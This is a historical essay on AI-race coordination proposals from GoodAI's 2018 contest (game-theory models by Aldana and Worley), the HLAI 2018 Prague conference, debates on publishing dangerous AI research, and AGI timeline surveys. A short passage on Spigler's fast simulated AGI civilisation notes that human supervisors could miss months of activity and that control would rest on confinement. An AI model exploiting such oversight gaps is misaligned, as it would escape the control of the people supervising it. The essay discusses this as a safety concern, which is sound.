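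The classification shows how much a local solution leaves undone, but it gives little help in choosing what to do. Turchin and Denkenberger listed 14 ways to influence the race, including changing the number of teams and the amount of openness, and warned that their effects are hard to predict. More teams could mean more AIs to keep each other in check, but they cited the 2013 race model for the worry that more teams bring more risk. They thought the most likely path was gradual progress at several large companies, which left open how to stop a rogue AI from emerging inside one of them.

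### When states would cooperate

Aldana (2018), in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, asked when two states, most likely the United States and China, would keep to an agreement on safe AI development. For two equally placed states, his formulas come down to three quantities. Let r be the value of a state's share in the joint programme, minus the harm it expects from that programme. Let v be the expected benefit of its own separate project, minus the expected harm. And let k be the harm it expects from its rival's separate project. The state's payoffs are then:

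| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | r | r − k |
| State defects | r + v | v − k |

If r is positive, the outcome depends on v. When v is greater than r + k, the game is Deadlock, in which both states prefer to act alone. When v lies between r and r + k, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by defecting, although both would be better off cooperating. When v lies between 0 and r, it is Chicken, in which each does best by doing the opposite of the other. When v is negative, each does best by cooperating, whatever its rival does.

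In one of Aldana's examples, each state's own project has a 50% chance of producing a beneficial AI worth 10 and a 50% chance of producing a harmful one worth −9, so its expected payoff is v = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The joint programme has a 90% chance of success, with the benefit shared equally, and a 10% chance of harm, so each state's expected payoff is r = 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. These payoffs make the game Chicken. If the states come to believe that a harmful AI would be worth −11, v falls to −0.5 and both should cooperate. This supports Aldana's advice to convince the public and political leaders that the danger is grave.

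Aldana calls the cooperative case a Stag Hunt, but his numbers do not fit that game. In a Stag Hunt, both states do best if both cooperate, but a state that expects its rival to defect should defect too. His general description has this feature, although he writes that cooperation is the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. In his worked example, cooperation is dominant. The difference matters for policy because in a true Stag Hunt, two states could agree about the danger and still race for lack of trust.

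In the formulas, a cheating state also keeps its full share of the joint programme. Expelling cheats would make defection less attractive, so the theory may underestimate the prospects of agreements with good monitoring. Aldana himself noted that a third state might join the race, that the probabilities are hard to estimate, and that the theory leaves out repeated dealings between the same states.

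### Self-regulation in 2018 and now

Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* addressed enforcement by proposing a self-regulatory organisation, a voluntary body through which an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Advertisers and American doctors have such bodies. One for AGI could certify safety work, inspect companies, arrange for them to share discoveries, and impose fines agreed by contract. It might also require the shutdown of an AGI built outside the agreement.

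Worley used a model of two companies to show why penalties would be necessary. Each company spends $585 billion on developing AGI. If only one races, it wins and makes a profit of $175 billion, while the other loses its entire investment. If both race or both cooperate, they tie and each makes a profit of $87.5 billion. For a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or cooperate, racing earns $131.25 billion on average and cooperating loses $248.75 billion. Worley concluded that the penalty for racing must be larger than the difference, $380 billion.

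The calculations are flawed. They use an annual output of $64 billion for the G20 economies, where Worley evidently meant trillion. Two companies that each spent $585 billion and split a market worth $760 billion would also lose $205 billion each. Even on Worley's own figures, a company certain that its rival was racing would be $672.5 billion better off if it raced too, so a fine of $380 billion would not stop a race already under way. The broader point is still sound despite these errors. In the model, companies lose nothing when both race, because the danger falls on everyone else, so they have no financial reason to stop unless someone gives them one.

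Worley acknowledged practical obstacles. Industries usually regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, and in 2018 few people were pressing for laws on AGI. Self-regulation in finance had failed to prevent the 2008 crisis. A self-regulatory body for AGI could shut out qualified researchers or make the field look safer than it was, and it would have little power over the military.

Political conditions have changed since then. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), though none had become law. The industry has also moved closer to Worley's idea. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and that anyone wanting to go past a limit first prove they have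 adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

Any such agreement needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Worley's question about penalties is equally urgent, because a company that expects a rival to break the limits has a strong reason to break them first.

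### What became of the Challenge

Yampolskiy invited the winners of GoodAI's $15,000 in prizes to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger published their classification in the journal in February 2019 as *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, with the ethicist Brian Patrick Green as a third author. Worley revised his entry for the special issue and posted it online in November 2018. The *Yale Review of International Studies* published Aldana's paper.

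No further rounds followed. Rosa had promised to continue gradual learning in 2018, and that July he wrote that another round on the AI race would probably use concrete performance indicators and test how robust the solutions were. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, a later summary, lists only the first two rounds, with a total of 698 registrations and 72 submissions.

GoodAI did support another contest, the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, which Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised. The contest tested AI agents on problems adapted from research on animal intelligence. Some only required finding food in an empty arena. Crosby, Beyret and Shanahan explain in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that in harder ones the agent had to work out which object would help it reach otherwise inaccessible food. GoodAI's *Animal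 olympics results* reports more than 60 entries. Competitors knew little about the tests in advance, but they could try their agents on 300 representative problems and see a score for each of ten categories. GoodAI had wanted a similar combination of hidden tasks, objective scoring and regular feedback for its second attempt at gradual learning.

GoodAI announced a total of $22,000 in cash prizes for its own two rounds, or 0.44% of the $5 million fund. This excludes any money it gave to the Animal-AI Olympics.

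## The Human-Level AI conference in Prague

HLAI 2018 ran from 22 to 25 August 2018, a month after GoodAI announced the winners of its race contest. It combined the AGI Society's conference with meetings of two neighbouring fields, biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA) and neural-symbolic learning and reasoning (NeSy). GoodAI added a programme for the general public. According to Rosa, over 500 people came to hear more than 40 speakers.

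### Three communities and their joint meetings

BICA researchers design complete artificial minds, using living ones as inspiration. They hope to copy qualities that machines often lack, such as robustness and the ability to adapt to new surroundings. Besold (2018) explained in *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18* that they understand "biological" very broadly and borrow from psychology, linguistics, ethics and the study of storytelling. Their conference offered an informal setting for ambitious ideas, whether or not these had practical value or solid evidence.

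NeSy researchers try to combine two kinds of AI with opposite strengths. Neural networks learn from examples and are good at perception, such as recognising images and speech. Symbolic systems apply explicit rules to stated facts, which suits them to reasoning, planning and explaining their conclusions. In a combined system, a network might recognise a red light and an approaching car, and a logical rule might then determine which driver has to stop. The NeSy workshops began in Edinburgh in 2005, and Prague hosted the thirteenth, as well as the ninth BICA conference.

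The AGI conference accepted any approach that contributed to general intelligence, so its subject overlapped with those of the other two. Besold's call listed neural-symbolic processing and agent architectures among the topics for AGI papers. The three groups were also small compared with the rest of AI research.

They first met jointly at The New School in New York on 16–19 July 2016, along with a workshop series on AI and cognition that did not take part in 2018. The organisers of HLAI 2016 described it as a joint effort by the main academic events devoted to recreating human-level intelligence. The events shared keynote lectures and an opening reception but kept separate programmes and registration. The meeting started the day after a much larger AI conference, IJCAI, ended in the same city. In *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018),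 Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI said the arrangement was repeated because it was better for everyone to meet in one place than in many.

### Who organised the conference

Tarek Besold, a researcher in neural-symbolic AI, was general chair in both New York and Prague. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* credits him with creating the combined event in Prague. Each of the three meetings also had its own chair: Ben Goertzel for AGI, Alexei Samsonovich for BICA and Artur d'Avila Garcez for NeSy.

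GoodAI was the local host and ran the conference on a non-profit basis. Afanasjeva led the company's work on the conference. GoodAI organised the public Future of AI track and two panels, one on investment in AGI and innovation policy, the other on the AI race and its effects on society. Sponsors and partners included Facebook, Microsoft, Škoda Auto's DigiLab, the drug company MSD, Goertzel's SingularityNET, the City of Prague and the Czech Technical University. The group was broader than at the AGI conference in Berlin three years earlier, when most sponsors came from the AGI community.

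The specialist meetings took place on 22–24 August and the public programme on 24–25 August. Technický týdeník, a Czech technical newspaper, listed the venues as the university's Faculty of Mechanical Engineering, the National Technical Library and the Hybernia Theatre.

The venture capitalists and other financing experts on GoodAI's investment panel concluded that a truly general AI would need government money, according to Futurism's *hlai conference* page. GoodAI itself, by contrast, had relied on one man's fortune, and private investors have since paid for most of the development of the leading AI systems.

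### From robots to simulated civilisations

The AGI part of the programme had 19 talks of 15 minutes each and ten posters. The AGI Conference's schedule included work on a robot controlled by simulated nerve cells, a model of emotion for a reasoning program, and an attempt to apply Kant's aesthetics to "contemplative" machines. Josef Urban gave a keynote on mathematics that computers can understand. When the organisers cancelled a workshop on AI for space exploration two weeks before the conference, Joscha Bach agreed to lead a panel on machine consciousness in its place. Two talks on cumulative learning, in which a machine builds new knowledge on old, were close to the subject of GoodAI's first contest round.

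In *The Temporal Singularity*, one of the most speculative papers, Spigler (2018) imagined a group of AGIs living in a simulated world that runs faster than ours. They might use the extra time to design better computers, which would allow the simulation to run faster still. A simulated civilisation could then go through thousands or millions of years of history in a very short time as measured outside the simulation. This would require the AGIs to run faster but not to become cleverer.

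Spigler estimated the computing power required by assuming that one human-level agent needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that the simulated world itself costs almost nothing. The total is then

number of agents × speed-up × 10¹⁶.

A hundred agents at normal speed, or ten agents at ten times normal speed, would need 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Spigler estimated the minimum for a self-accelerating simulation at between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹, which the fastest supercomputer might reach between 2020 and 2040. The fastest machines have since passed the lower figure. The estimate for a single agent is very uncertain, because published figures for simulating a brain range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵.

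The simulated scientists could do mathematics at full speed, but they would still have to wait while someone outside the simulation ran physical experiments and built new hardware at the ordinary pace. Spigler thought they could alternate between fast theoretical work inside and slower tests outside, and accepted that this might limit the overall gain.

Speed would make such a system harder to control. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulated year would last less than nine hours, so human supervisors could miss months of activity overnight. Even useful inventions might arrive faster than society could absorb them. Spigler compared this to giving the Middle Ages a full stockpile of thermonuclear weapons. He identified the danger clearly but proposed little to counter it beyond existing ideas for confining an AI.

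In a poster on safety, Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester argued that an AGI able to monitor itself would still need outside safeguards before anyone used it in the real world. One was "red teaming", in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. They also thought developers would need to understand their own values better, because people have to know what they want before they can turn it into ranked goals for a machine. Companies now use red teaming routinely, but the problem of specifying values is still open.

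In the public track, Irina Higgins of DeepMind talked about applying neuroscience to AI, and Ryota Kanai of the Japanese company Araya talked about artificial consciousness as a path to AGI. Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, who had been a juror in GoodAI's first contest round, discussed learning and communication. Another speaker, Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs, works on programs that evolve by variation and selection, and questions the usual practice of giving a program a fixed goal. Explaining his view to Velinger, Afanasjeva said that people often solve a problem when they have stopped working on it, and that an AI might likewise benefit from time to explore.

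The organisers also told the public about the risks. Jan Romportl of the Czech company AI Startup Incubator, a guest of the conference, said at a press briefing that intelligence and values are completely independent, so nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be friendly. Romportl still favoured taking the risk, because AGI might be the only way to solve humanity's gravest problems.

### Whether to publish a dangerous discovery

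The race panel met on Friday 24 August and included finalists from GoodAI's contest. Near the end, someone in the audience asked what a scientist should do after discovering how to build an evil AGI. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* records five answers.

Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the American military research agency, would have published at once. She had told Futurism that no technology is evil in itself, and other people might find good uses for this one. The questioner then added that no good could ever come of it. Irakli Beridze, who ran a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge both said not to publish. Alexey Turchin, one of the contest winners, wanted only trustworthy people to have access, and compared this to giving a grenade to a trained soldier but not to a child. Tak Lo, an investor in start-ups, offered to buy the AGI,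 probably as a joke.

The question was too easy because it assumed that the discovery could do no good. Researchers usually have to decide about work that could be both useful and harmful, without being sure which will matter more. Someone else may also make the discovery, in which case secrecy only gains time. Turchin's answer is the most useful for such cases because it allows for options between full publication and silence. Futurism's reporter objected that a grenade causes death and destruction whoever uses it. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not affect the case for restricting access.

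Computer scientists elsewhere were discussing the same problem. Less than two weeks before the panel, Axios reported in *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that some experts wanted to end the habit of publishing everything regardless of possible harm. Starting in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, citing the danger of misuse.

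### Worley and the researcher with a dangerous idea

Gordon Worley, another finalist on the panel, met a researcher at the conference who faced this problem in practice. The researcher had an idea that might take AI in a dangerous direction and did not know whether to publish it, keep it secret or do something else. Worley suggested contacting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

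Worley's *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018) describes this researcher as an exception. Most of the others Worley talked to either worked on making AI more capable and left safety aside, or thought AGI needed only the ordinary caution of any engineering discipline. Worley's explanation was that they hadn't thought seriously about safety and were reluctant to accept an idea that would disrupt their life's work. Worley was probably right that most researchers paid little attention to safety. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) found that most AGI projects were not active on safety. But Worley was already convinced of the danger, and some researchers may have had better reasons for their views than the ones Worley gave.

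In reply to the post, Rosa said that many researchers ignored safety simply because they had spent too little time on it, and that they often changed their minds once they learned more. GoodAI had gone through such a change in 2015.

Worley proposed a "sink" for dangerous research, a trusted organisation to which anyone could bring a worrying idea. Cybersecurity and biomedicine already had similar procedures. Somebody would have to design a process for AI, find an organisation to host it, publicise it and keep showing researchers that it worked. Worley recommended MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, as the host.

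One reader, who admired both institutes, replied that most mainstream AI researchers would not accept either in this role, since few people outside the effective altruism movement and the San Francisco Bay Area knew their work, beyond having heard of Bostrom. The reader suggested a more widely respected network, such as the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. It could start with present-day risks, such as research that makes surveillance easier, and gain the experience needed to judge work on AGI later. This seems the stronger plan, because a researcher who doubts that AGI is dangerous has little reason to consult an institute known for saying that it is. FHI also closed in 2024, so it could not have provided a permanent home.

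Other readers of the *HLAI 2018 Field Report* asked how the sink would work. One wondered what would count as dangerous, since nearly all AI research could bring AGI closer. Worley replied that the service was for ideas that researchers themselves found worrying. Worley was unsure what would happen after a researcher made contact. The adviser might recommend publishing without certain details, keeping the idea secret or destroying all record of it. Worley thought much of the benefit would come from giving researchers someone to talk to about such decisions. This aim is modest but realistic, although the service would not reach researchers who see no danger in their work.

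Worley hoped to be at least halfway to these goals by HLAI 2020, but there was no third HLAI. dblp's *Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI)* lists only the 2016 and 2018 meetings. The AGI Conference met separately online on 22–26 June 2020, and the BICA Society held its own meeting that October, according to its *BICA*AI 2020* (2020). The pandemic may explain why the two groups did not meet jointly that year, but they did not revive the joint conference afterwards.

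### Two surveys of when AGI would arrive

GoodAI and SingularityNET polled people at the conference about the future of AI. The most popular forecast, chosen by 37%, was that AGI would arrive in five to ten years. Another 28% expected it within twenty years, and 2% thought it would never come. These figures account for 67% of the answers. According to Afanasjeva, the share expecting AGI in five to ten years had been above 40% halfway through the conference.

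The two main reports of the poll describe it differently, and neither gives the number of respondents or the exact question. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018), a republished Futurism article, refers to "human-level AI" within ten years. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) refers to AGI in five to ten. It also reports that 59% of respondents named military uses among the biggest threats and 39% named surveillance. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the poll a "practice survey" for a larger one, and it should be read that way. Headlines attributing the results to "experts" claimed too much, since the conference was also open to the public.

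Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used a more careful method. They approached people at random at HLAI and at two larger AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, held in Stockholm in July 2018. They avoided the term AGI and asked when AI would be able to do a given percentage of "human tasks", meaning everything people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. In a "narrow" forecast, many separate systems could share the work, while a "broad" forecast required a single system that could do a wide variety of tasks.

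The survey received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from HLAI. The completion rates in the paper do not match these counts. The paper reports 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for the Stockholm conferences. But at HLAI, 45 of the 120 people who supplied an email address completed the survey, which is 37.5%, and at the Stockholm conferences 119 of 286 people completed it, which is 41.6%.

To compare the conferences, Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of each person's forecast, which was the number of years before the system would, in that person's view, have a 50% chance of being possible. The model took account of occupation, region and gender. For the most demanding system, the coefficient β for HLAI was −0.774, which means that its attendees expected to wait about 0.46 (e^−0.774) times as long as similar people at the other conferences.

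| AI able to do | Median wait, all respondents | Coefficient for HLAI | HLAI wait relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 10 years | −0.378 | 69% |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 25 years | −0.676 | 51% |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 32.5 years | −0.687 | 50% |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 50 years | −0.624 | 54% |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 50 years | −0.774 | 46% |

If someone in Stockholm expected to wait 50 years for the last of these systems, a similar person in Prague would have expected to wait about 23. The difference is statistically clear for every system except the first, where the evidence is weaker. Individuals still disagreed widely, and the whole model explains less than 8% of the variation in forecasts for the most demanding system.

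Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% forecasts. For the last system, this gap was about 47% as long as at the other conferences. But their expected wait for that system was also 46% as long, so their uncertainty was almost the same in proportion to the wait.

People who think AGI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it, and this probably explains much of the difference. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* makes this point about an earlier AGI conference. The data-science website KDnuggets (2018) polled its readers in January 2018, which allows a rough comparison. Of more than 1,200 voters, 22.5% expected AGI within ten years and 11.7% said never. Those voters also chose to take part, but they had not travelled to a meeting on human-level AI. Goertzel, whose company helped run the Prague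 poll and stood to benefit from interest in AGI, presented the Prague results as a sign that experts were coming to accept early dates for AGI.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The optimists may have been right despite their bias. Their ten years end in August 2028, and by September 2026 the head of Nvidia was saying that AGI had arrived, though the AGI Society disputed this. The question *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets a much higher standard, which is that AI must do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimate there in 2026 was April 2028, which is also within the ten years.

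AI has not reached that standard yet. The hardest question in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is demanding in a different way, because it covers the tasks people are paid to do, including physical work.

The conference's speakers had disagreed as much as the survey respondents. In a light-hearted round of guesses on the last day about when AGI would arrive, Rosa said ten years, Kanai said 2030 and John Langford of Microsoft said perhaps 20 years. Mikolov guessed 50 years, and Stanley somewhere between 20 and 2,000. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and joked that he would delay AGI until then to have a better party. As of early December 2026, the shorter guesses look much more plausible than Mikolov's.

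Many attendees seem to have been less accurate about how AI would advance. Worley reported that nearly everyone at the conference thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, lacked something essential in its 2018 form, and concluded that AGI would require a new approach. Today's leading systems are still large neural networks, though developers have changed their design and training considerably since then. Goertzel was more accurate in saying that the core algorithms already existed. He expected progress to come from connecting them in new ways, but much of it has come from training larger networks on more data.
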